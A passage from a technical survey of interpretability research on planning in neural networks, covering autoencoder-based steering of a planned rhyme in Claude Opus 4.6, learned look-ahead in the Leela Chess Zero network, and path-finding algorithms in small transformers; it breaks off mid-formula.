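Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the state of Opus 4.6 at the line break, about two-thirds of the way up the network. The description repeatedly predicted a line ending in "rabbit", with suggestions such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". The researchers changed every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. They then reconstructed a state from each version and took the difference:

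Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

They added this vector only at the line break and only at the layer they had trained the autoencoder on. The strength α sets the length of the added vector relative to the state, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the state.

In the two-number model introduced earlier, the state (3, 1) gives "night" a probability of 0.88 and "rain" a probability of 0.12. Suppose the reconstructor returns (2, 1) for a description that mentions "night" and (1, 2) for the same description with "rain". Subtracting the first reconstruction from the second gives (−1, 1). With α = 0.5, the state becomes about (1.9, 2.1) and the probability of "night" falls to 0.44. With α = 1, it falls to 0.08. The first reconstruction should have been (3, 1), but the subtraction cancels any error that both reconstructions share.

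The method assumes that the difference between two states can represent a change of word. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related assumption on four open models. They combined states as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and had the verbalizer describe the result. When the states were taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87 per cent of descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none contained the subtracted one. At later positions in the prompt, the smaller models gave weaker results. These tests concern the verbalizer, not the reconstructor that the couplet edit depends on.

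In the couplet, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions at strengths of 0.5 and above. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and appeared about equally often. One edited line ended "like a ferocious mouse" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50 per cent but do not define success. They also report that fewer than 80 per cent of the steered lines ended in either "mouse" or "house", because the text partly broke down. The 50 per cent is unlikely to be the share of lines ending in "mouse" at a single steering strength, since an even split between the two words would leave each with under 40 per cent.

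Some completions were odd. One read "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a note in brackets that the humour was intentional. The researchers conclude that the edit "does not induce a fully coherent alternative plan".

In the edited description, "mouse" appears about a dozen times and "house" only twice, so the number of mentions alone does not explain the endings. "House" replaced "habit", which had been the second candidate in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The edit changed the ending, but neither new word rhymes with "grab it".

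The test gives little evidence about backward planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted line endings but did not measure whether the earlier words fit them. The published line still makes a comparison, and "ferocious" leads up to "mouse" no better than "starving" would.

### Why the edit only partly worked

The researchers offer three possible reasons. The plan may matter most at a layer other than the one they edited, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may reproduce it imperfectly.

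A second test gives some support to the first reason. The researchers replaced the whole state at the line break instead of adding a difference to it. The replacement was the reconstruction from the "mouse" description, scaled to the original state's length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku test used an autoencoder for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned rhyme. The comparison is suggestive, but the two tests used different models as well as different layers.

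Replacement may also have failed in Opus 4.6 because later tokens could still get the old rhyme from the first line, as they can in Gemma3 27B, or from the lower layers at the line break. Steering can be made strong enough to outweigh those sources, which would explain why it worked.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide further evidence that the layer matters. They used Qwen3-8B and an autoencoder trained on layer 24. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the verbalizer reported it more reliably from the states at layers 12 and 18 than from the state at layer 24. Giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once made it more sensitive to such injections. Adding a summary of earlier positions clearly improved results on only one test, identifying the period in which a book was written. They did not test rhymes, so it remains unknown whether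 a plan in Opus 4.6 is spread over several tokens.

Imperfect reconstruction is probably the least important of the three for the steering test, because the subtraction cancels errors that both reconstructions share. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used the same edit-and-subtract step on the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B, and the edits had the intended effects even though the autoencoder's FVE on reasoning text was only 0.30. At points where the model was about to continue normally, Vitenko replaced the end of the description with a prediction that the model would double-check its work. The share of next paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt rose from 8.8 to 35.1 per cent. With a random vector of the same length, the share was 6.5 per cent.

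### How reliable the descriptions are

The description edited in the couplet experiment describes the prompt poorly. It mentions a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and a request for help with rhymes, but the prompt contains neither. It also wrongly gives the last word of the first line as "rabbit". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses another phrase invented for the same couplet, "Wearing my white jacket", as an example of how the method can be wrong.

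Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in descriptions of ordinary text. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, although reconstruction improved.

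They also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual claims. All of these claims were about the input text. A claim about the model's state, such as "the model plans to write 'rabbit'", is harder to check because no transcript contains the answer.

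A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows that accurate reconstruction does little to ensure that the descriptions are true. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and gave another a warm start on deliberately false statements about each text. After the warm start, the second had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.33, against 0.61 for the first. After reinforcement learning, the second reached 0.68 and the first 0.70. But a Claude model judged only 0.7 per cent of the second autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the first.

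This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and the reconstructor depends heavily on that quote. False statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. The experiment used a small model and relatively little data. According to the paper, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder does much better: 64 per cent of its claims about themes and 24 per cent of its claims about details were plausible. But a good reconstruction score for Opus 4.6 would not by itself be evidence that the model plans to write "rabbit".

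Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description can identify a state without correctly stating what the state does. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the state, so a false account of its role can score as well as a true one. In the couplet, "rabbit" could be the subject of the poem, the supposed last word of the first line or the planned ending, and the description uses it in all three ways. If each use leads to the same reconstruction, training does not push the verbalizer toward the correct one.

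Better training can reduce the false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a language model acted as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims the judge can check, so it does not directly improve statements about plans.

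### What steering adds to a doubtful description

The edit reaches Opus 4.6 only as a vector, added at the line break before the model has written any of the second line. The model never reads the description itself. When the second line then ends with a word from the edited text, the state at the line break must be able to influence a word several tokens later. This holds even if every sentence in the description is false. Šekrst and Geld also regard steering, unlike the reconstruction score, as a real test of what a state does.

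The edit is weaker evidence that the unedited state contained a plan for "rabbit". The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might have guessed "rabbit" from a state that represented only a carrot, a playful poem and the sound of "grab it". Even then, subtracting "rabbit" and adding "mouse" could change the ending, just as injecting "green" worked in poems where Claude 3.5 Haiku had no plan to write it. The case for an existing plan in Opus 4.6 therefore rests partly on the description and partly on the similarity to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where suppressing "rabbit" features without adding a replacement changed the ending.

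The edit was also broad, changing the animal, the food and the predicted rhyme together, so the result cannot show which of these changes mattered. Editing only the predicted last words would have been a better test of whether the model had planned the ending.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their vector might just promote "mouse" in general. To address this, they ran a different experiment in which a user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the model's state at the end of the formula, and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit replaced no number and did not swap "even" for "odd", so it is less likely that the vector directly promoted the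 answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the vector may act like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised, in which case the result would not reveal what the model had represented before steering.

The couplet experiment lacks a control that would help separate these readings. A researcher could write two short texts by hand, one about a poem ending in "rabbit" and one about a poem ending in "mouse", and steer with the difference between their reconstructions. If this changed the rhyme equally well, the verbalizer's description of the actual state would have contributed nothing to the effect. Vitenko names the same gap in the experiments on reasoning. Researchers outside Anthropic can run this control on open models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and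 several trained autoencoders. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demo for Gemma 27B and Llama 70B, includes an example on planning in poetry.

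## Future moves in a chess-playing network

It is easier to tell in chess than in verse whether one step prepares for a later one. If a player gives up a knight to deliver checkmate soon after, the sacrifice makes sense only because of the checkmate, and any chess engine can confirm this.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this kind of preparation inside the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses a neural network to explore many sequences of moves before choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues studied only the network, which picks a move in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

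### Squares instead of words

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It takes a chess board as input and does not produce text. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own residual stream. Attention is unmasked, so every square can attend to every other.

The network scores a move from the final states of two squares, the source square s that the piece leaves and the target square t where it lands:

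logit(s → t) = u(s) · v(t)

Here u(s) and v(t) are vectors that small output networks compute from the two states. The softmax function turns the logits of all legal moves into probabilities. The chess network therefore has to gather the information for its immediate move on that move's squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about later moves on the squares of those moves.

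Leela's developers trained this network to reproduce the results of an earlier version's searches, so training rewarded moves whose benefit appears only several turns later.

### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues count each turn by either player as one move. In their main example, White has only one winning first move, and the best line runs as follows:

1. White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the black king on h8.
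2. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

Leela finds the knight move from the puzzle's starting position alone. To test whether the coming rook move influences this choice, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activations for one square, at one layer, into the run on the original board. In this puzzle, they changed the board at h6, which lies between the rook's destination and the king.

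In an early layer, patching h6 had the strongest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer, patching g6, where the knight lands, had the strongest effect, which also follows from how the network scores moves. In the middle layers, patching h4 had the strongest effect, even though no piece stands there at the start and the rook would reach it only on the third move.

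### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a record of the best line for both sides. A network could solve many of these from simple cues, so they used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, as a filter. They discarded a puzzle if

- the weak network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10 per cent,
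- Leela gave any of the player's moves less than 50 per cent, or
- the weak network gave the opponent's reply less than 50 per cent.

The last condition removed puzzles in which the third move depends on the opponent's reply. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained. Many of them involve sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent before filtering.

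The weak network also helped to choose the altered boards. A program added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved another piece to an empty square. It kept a change only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent and the weak network's log odds for that move, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a move with probability p, fell by no more than 0.2. From these changes, the program picked the one that least affected the weak network's predictions. Patching with such boards therefore targets computations that Leela performs but the weak network does not.

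### The third move's target square

Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues recorded the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 37 per cent. The comparison is strict because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever of about 61 others had the largest effect.

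The target of the second move had no similar effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or removing the best reply may not make the first move look worse.

The effects vary a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner says that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. He could explain the ones he examined by hand, but adds that this "maybe" should not convince readers. All the effects are also weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

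### Head 12 in layer 12

If the state at h4 affects the choice of knight to g6, information must move from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was from the first move's target square to the third move's target square. In the example, g6 would attend to h4, which would move information from h4 to g6.

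They then set only that weight to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect in so many puzzles is remarkable for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position. In most puzzles, though, removing the weight did less damage, and other heads probably carry similar information.

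The timing fits the patching results. The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square dominates after layer 12.

### Heads that follow the pieces

Other heads have attention patterns that look like the legal moves of one kind of piece. By inspecting examples, Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. A rook head, for instance, links h4 to the squares a rook could reach from there. These heads could help the network compute what a piece would do after a future move.

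To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they blocked attention to that move's target square. They left the link to the move's source square intact, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

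These heads also do simpler work, such as identifying which pieces currently attack each other. The experiment shows that the network needs information about what a rook on h4 could reach, but it doesn't show that the network computes the moves in order.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, modelled on the way L12H12 computes its attention. Given the first move's target square t₁, it estimates the probability that square y is the third move's target:

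P(t₃ = y) = softmax( (U·h(y)) · (V·h(t₁)) + c )

where h is the state of a square after a given layer, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92 per cent of held-out puzzles. The same probe trained on a network with random weights reached 15 per cent, so the probe does not work out the answer from the board by itself.

This high figure is possible because Leela solves all of the puzzles and each has one clear continuation. As with probes for rhymes, the result shows that the information is present. Jenner says in the interview that subtracting the probe's direction from the network's state often made Leela play worse, but that other changes of similar size did too. He also had no experiment in which adding a vector made the network play a different move of his choosing. This is an important gap compared with the couplet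 studies, in which injecting "green" produced lines ending in "green".

### Up to the seventh move

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines in the same network. He reused the original puzzles and added 2,200 with a best line of seven moves, of which the player makes four and the opponent three. (He gives the thresholds for the original filter as 5 per cent for the first move and 70 per cent for the reply, both stricter than those in the paper by Jenner and colleagues.)

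Patching the fifth move's target square lowered the odds of the correct first move in most types of puzzle, sometimes strongly. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker, because patching had a small effect and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can use.

How much a later move matters depends on the type of position. The effect is usually strongest when the opponent has just captured the piece the player moved and the player's next move goes somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. It is weakest when the player's next move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The same ordering holds for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. In some types of puzzle, L12H12 also carries information from the target square of the fifth move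 to that of the first. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network applies one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate rule for each.

Head L12H12 matters most in positions that lead to checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in longer lines without checkmate. The large effects in the original study therefore apply to a particular kind of position. In the comments on his write-up of the project, Jenner says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

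### Look-ahead along one line and search over many

That account is Jenner (2024), a LessWrong forum post with the same title as the paper. Jenner separates two abilities that readers of the paper tend to confuse. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves along one line of play and uses them to choose its next move. It searches if it also compares several lines. For example, a network could follow a single promising line and fall back on some safe move if that line turned out badly. This would be look-ahead but arguably not search.

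The paper claims only that Leela looks ahead, but Jenner suspects that it sometimes compares lines of play too. In the interview with Filan, he describes an unpublished test on a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack. The network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when only one of them was disrupted, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, as expected if either attack is enough to win. He did not find a way to repeat this on many puzzles.

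Cruz made a more systematic attempt, using about 600 puzzles selected from 4 million. In each puzzle, Leela gave at least 30 per cent probability to each of two first moves, and both moves led to a clear continuation. He patched in activations from altered boards on which neither line worked. Patching the target square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

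This is good evidence that the network represents the later moves of both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves sum to one, so weakening one line automatically makes the others more likely. L12H12 also carried information within each line, not between them. The network may therefore process the two lines separately until the softmax function ranks their first moves. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each published group.

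Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar arrangement in a newer Leela network. They replaced its MLPs and attention with sparse features and traced which features supported each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. In one position, White can deliver checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, which even a short search over all legal moves would find. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and another move, a pawn capture, 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the checkmate's lower probability to features that give too much weight to the defensive role of another pawn.

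### The case for pattern recognition

A commenter on Jenner's post argues that the experiments do not even establish look-ahead, because the network might instead have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves.

For the knight sacrifice, the network could learn during training that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Its choice of move would depend on whether the rook can use h4, so disrupting the state of that square would spoil the choice. Patching would give the same result for this network as for one that works through the sequence of moves.

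According to the commenter, a look-ahead algorithm generalises better than a learned pattern because it combines move prediction with an evaluation of the resulting position, so it can handle combinations that never appeared in training. A pattern has to be learned with all its conditions. If no training game contained a bishop blocking this checkmate, a network relying on patterns would not learn that the bishop makes the sacrifice fail, even if it had a general mechanism for computing where bishops can move.

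Jenner replies that there is no sharp boundary. A network might learn the pattern only for these squares, or also for its mirror image on the other side of the board. It might learn something more general, such as that the pawn on h7 cannot safely leave its file and so does not really protect g6. Further steps lead gradually to a general algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, and thinks the attention heads are evidence of mechanisms shared by a broad range of positions.

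The commenter answers that the objection does not require a sharp boundary, only that some networks that clearly just recognise patterns would produce the same experimental results. He proposes training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but removing one tactic from the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead could still play the tactic through and predict the checkmate. The commenter expects a real network to fail. Jenner expects it to succeed for a narrow tactic and is less sure about a broad one. He adds that success is more likely if the two tasks share most of the network.

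Nobody in the exchange ran this experiment. Cruz's finding that one head serves both the third and fifth moves suggests some generality, but he too says he cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested generalisation directly in a different network with 270 million parameters. The network chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, it played worse than programs that search explicitly. These results suggest that the network learned more than memorised positions but less than a general search procedure, though they don't show which mechanism produced the good moves.

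### What the network's own evaluation suggests

The commenter also expects real look-ahead to bring "very high certainty", even in a combination the player has never seen. Leela's value head, a second output, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) compares these estimates before and after the correct first move in 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which the right move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

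| Puzzles | Estimated chance of a win | Average over the network's possible next moves | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.0% | 70.4% | 88.6% |
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 23.0% | 75.6% |

The middle column weights the estimate after each possible move by the probability the network gives that move:

V̂(position) = Σ P(move) · V(position after move)

A program that searches bases its estimate on the best move instead of this average, so the estimate hardly changes when it plays that move. Leela's estimate rises by about 26 percentage points even in the puzzles it solves, and before the move it is closer to the average than to the value of the best move. This is evidence against a thorough search inside the network. It is weaker evidence against limited look-ahead, which could favour the right move without the value head giving a high chance of winning.

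### Correct moves that the network does not play

The forgotten puzzles also show that a network can compute a good continuation and then select a different move. Sandmann and colleagues switched off the contributions of every layer after a given point and read the move probabilities from what remained. In one puzzle, a rook sacrifice had a probability of 88 per cent at layer 10 but 12 per cent in the final output, behind two safer rook moves.

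They repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found much the same pattern. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect, and a probe for the third move reached 79 per cent, against 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In puzzles where patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move still led at the second-to-last layer, they also removed the single L12H12 weight. The correct move then lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed all the head's other weights. So the look-ahead helps produce the correct choice in the middle of the network, and later layers override that choice.

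Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, since 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in their set require a sacrifice. When they steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of them. Part of this improvement may come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward. On a broader set, the steered network solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 per cent of those the original network had not solved at any layer.

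### From chess to text

The Leela results are relevant to only one of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning. The representation of a later move influences the choice of an earlier move, as a planned rhyme should influence the words before it. Chess gives better evidence of this than most of the couplet experiments, because the sacrifice clearly depends on what follows. But the representation cannot cause the later move, because after Black takes the knight, the network receives a new board and computes everything again, with no key-value cache from the first pass. The chess experiments therefore cannot show that a plan persists from one output to the next.

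The two kinds of network also differ in where they can store information about future output. The square h4 exists from the start, so the chess network can store information about the rook move there, and any other square can read it. In a language model, the position of a future rhyme does not exist yet, so the model has to store the rhyme at an earlier position, such as the line break. L12H12 is roughly analogous to the two heads of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line, since all three copy information about later output to the place where the network uses it now.

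Chess may also favour look-ahead more than writing does. Leela learned from the results of search, and the puzzles it was tested on have one correct line with nearly forced replies. Most text has many acceptable continuations, and ordinary training on text rewards preparation only where the original writer prepared for something. Jenner also says in the interview with Filan that his findings are "unusually clean" because chess is a very simple domain, and that planning in a language model may look quite different.

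The method for choosing examples should transfer more easily. Jenner's post recommends using a weaker model as a filter in other domains too, so that researchers study inputs on which a strong model succeeds and a weak one fails. For couplets, this would mean excluding rhymes that a small, improvising model can also find.

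## Finding paths through trees and graphs

A chess network may find a good first move partly by recognising familiar patterns. Path-finding puzzles are harder to solve this way, because researchers can generate as many as they like, relabel them each time and make the first step depend on a goal several steps away.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, and a node without children is a leaf. Suppose the root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, C leads to F and G, and F leads to H. The task is to write the path from A to H, which is A, C, F, H. B and C look alike from A because each has two children, so someone working forwards may have to follow both branches. Working backwards is easier because each node has at most one parent. H's parent is F, F's parent is C, and C's parent is A, so the first step from A must be to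 C.

These puzzles test whether a model works out the steps between the start and the goal before writing the first one. The prompt names the goal, so the model doesn't have to choose a distant word itself, as it does for a rhyme.

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small language model to find paths through trees. The model has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. Its prompt lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree, then the goal, which is always a leaf, and then the root. The model then writes the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

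The researchers call the model's main algorithm backward chaining. On the tree above, it would run as follows:

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, so the position of H in the edge from F to H now contains F as well. At the last position, where the model has to choose the step after A, the head copies the goal, H.
2. In layer 2, the head finds the edge that ends in H and copies F to the last position.
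3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in F and copies C.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge that ends in C and copies A. The chain has reached the current node, and the model writes C.

Layer 1 only prepares the edges, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges this way, or five in this model.

Probes support the first step. At the position of an edge's second node, a probe could hardly identify the edge before layer 1 (an F1 score of 0.11) but identified it perfectly afterwards. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing. They replaced an internal state with one from a different input that should be equivalent if their account is right, and checked that the output stayed the same, whereas activation patching usually looks for a change.

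According to their account, the head in layer ℓ writes the node that lies ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. The output of the layer 3 head in the example should therefore be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has C two edges above the goal. They measured how much of the model's performance survived such swaps:

share recovered = ( loss after swap − loss of random guessing ) / ( normal loss − loss of random guessing )

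For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 100 per cent. This is strong evidence, because a swap would have scrambled any other information the model needed from the heads. For longer paths, the account still described the first four layers, but swaps in the last two made the model confidently wrong. The analysis covers only edge lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, although the training lists were in random order. Preliminary observations suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

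### Paths longer than the network can climb

When the goal is more than five edges away, the model combines several partial chains. It builds the extra chains at positions whose own content it doesn't use, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens.

For example, on a six-edge path through the nodes P, Q, R, S, T, U and V, with V as the goal, the last position has climbed three edges from V to S by layer 4. By then, a comma whose chain started at S has climbed three edges to P. Both chains contain S, so the last position can copy the comma's chain and get Q as the node after P. The researchers call this path merging.

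They tested it by replacing the states at register positions after layer 4 with states from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it substantially changed the model's predictions at greater distances. A probe could also read the expected partial chains from these positions, with an F1 score of about 0.93.

The register positions come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting points can't depend on the goal. They depend mostly on the register position. For example, one position usually started from the node labelled 6, unless that node was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. Whether a useful chain exists therefore depends partly on luck.

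The model also has a fallback that favours non-leaf children of the current node. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each of these edges raises the logit of its first node and lowers that of its second. The model also lowers the logits of nodes already on the path.

If each edge in the example tree had an effect of 1, B and C would both gain 2 when the model is at A. F would stay at 0, and D, E, G and H would lose 1. The rule narrows the choice to B and C but doesn't distinguish between them. It works better on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has fewer side branches. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing test but left the contributions of the register positions and of this rule intact, the model kept most of its performance at all path lengths.

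### Whether the network keeps the path

After writing C, the model could reuse the chain from H to A that it built one step earlier, or it could climb again from H. The evidence favours a new climb. The layer 1 head copies the goal to every position on the path, where a probe can recover it with perfect accuracy. After that layer, the new position contains all the information needed to repeat the climb. The old chain would also be hard to reuse, because it is complete only after layer 4 at the position of A and so would be available to the position of C only in the last two layers.

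Brinkmann and colleagues did not test reuse directly. They could test it by letting the model write C, altering the cached states at A without changing any token, and checking whether the model still writes F.

The model computes the partial chains, by contrast, only once, while reading the edges, and they stay in the key-value cache for every later step. Later positions read these stored results, as they do with the rhyme at the line break. But the model builds the chains before it has read the goal, so they are closer to a partial map of the graph than to a plan for a particular path.

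### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found a faster algorithm in networks trained on a wider class of graphs. The edges have a direction and never form a loop, but a node can have several parents. The network outputs only the next node on a path to the goal, so it has no later steps to save results for. In the main experiments, it had no causal mask, and neither did the chess network.

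In these networks, the position of each node v stores a set R(v) of nodes reachable from it. At each layer, attention picks a node u in that set and merges the two sets:

R(v) ← R(v) ∪ R(u)

Suppose each node on a path of eight edges starts with only the next node in its set. Because all the sets grow in parallel, one merge extends their reach to two steps, a second to four and a third to eight, whereas backward chaining would need eight layers. In the example tree, C's set would come to include H and B's would not, so the first step would be to C.

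The researchers did not start from a guess about particular heads. They reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

1. They ran the network and recorded its attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, they set each of the final token's attention weights to zero, and then to a large value. A weight counted as important if either change lowered the answer's logit by more than a threshold.
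3. They did the same in earlier layers, and also counted weights that affected the important ones in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they changed one node label or removed one position from the input, to find out which parts of the input the weight depended on.
5. Starting at the first layer, they kept the operations whose required information earlier operations could have supplied, and discarded those with no route to the answer.

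They considered an input explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the final token. They applied this test to 2,000 inputs and found that merging explained almost all of them in well-trained networks, but they did not find merging in an untrained one. They acknowledge that the trained networks may also use other rules.

The networks don't always merge the largest sets available, so their reach doesn't fully double at each layer. This may be why a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no deeper ones.

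Success depended heavily on the training data. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly even at five steps. A six-layer network trained on an equal mix of distances was almost perfect up to 20 steps, the most its input could hold.

The task was much harder to learn on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the size increased. Larger networks did not need noticeably less training to learn the task on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Letting a network write out its search reduced the number of layers it needed, but the task remained harder to learn on larger graphs.

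### Why the training graphs matter

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation for this sensitivity to data. It proves an exact limit on when a simplified transformer without a causal mask can tell whether two nodes are connected. With L layers and no negative weights, the transformer can handle every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, but not every graph with longer distances.

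The reach triples with each layer because attention compares whole neighbourhoods. If each node's state covers everything within r steps, the states of two nodes up to 2r steps apart overlap. Copying the other node's state then extends the reach by another r steps, to 3r. Two layers can therefore cover 9 steps and three layers 27.

Training on graphs within this limit favours the general algorithm, whereas training on deeper graphs favours a shortcut of predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. When Ye and colleagues removed the training graphs that were too deep, both the simplified and the standard networks learned the algorithm. Brinkmann and colleagues' model also relies on a shortcut when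 it has too few layers for its main algorithm to finish.

### Finding a path without representing it

A network can also find paths without working through the nodes in between. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer language models to write the shortest path between two nodes in graphs of up to ten nodes. The models reached 99.42 per cent accuracy on unseen graphs, and the researchers found no evidence of a layer-by-layer search.

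Instead, the first layer seems to arrange the edges on a kind of map, with nearby edges close together. Graph theory has a standard way to draw such a map. Treat each edge as a point, link two points if their edges share a node, and compute

M = I − D^(−1/2) · A · D^(−1/2)

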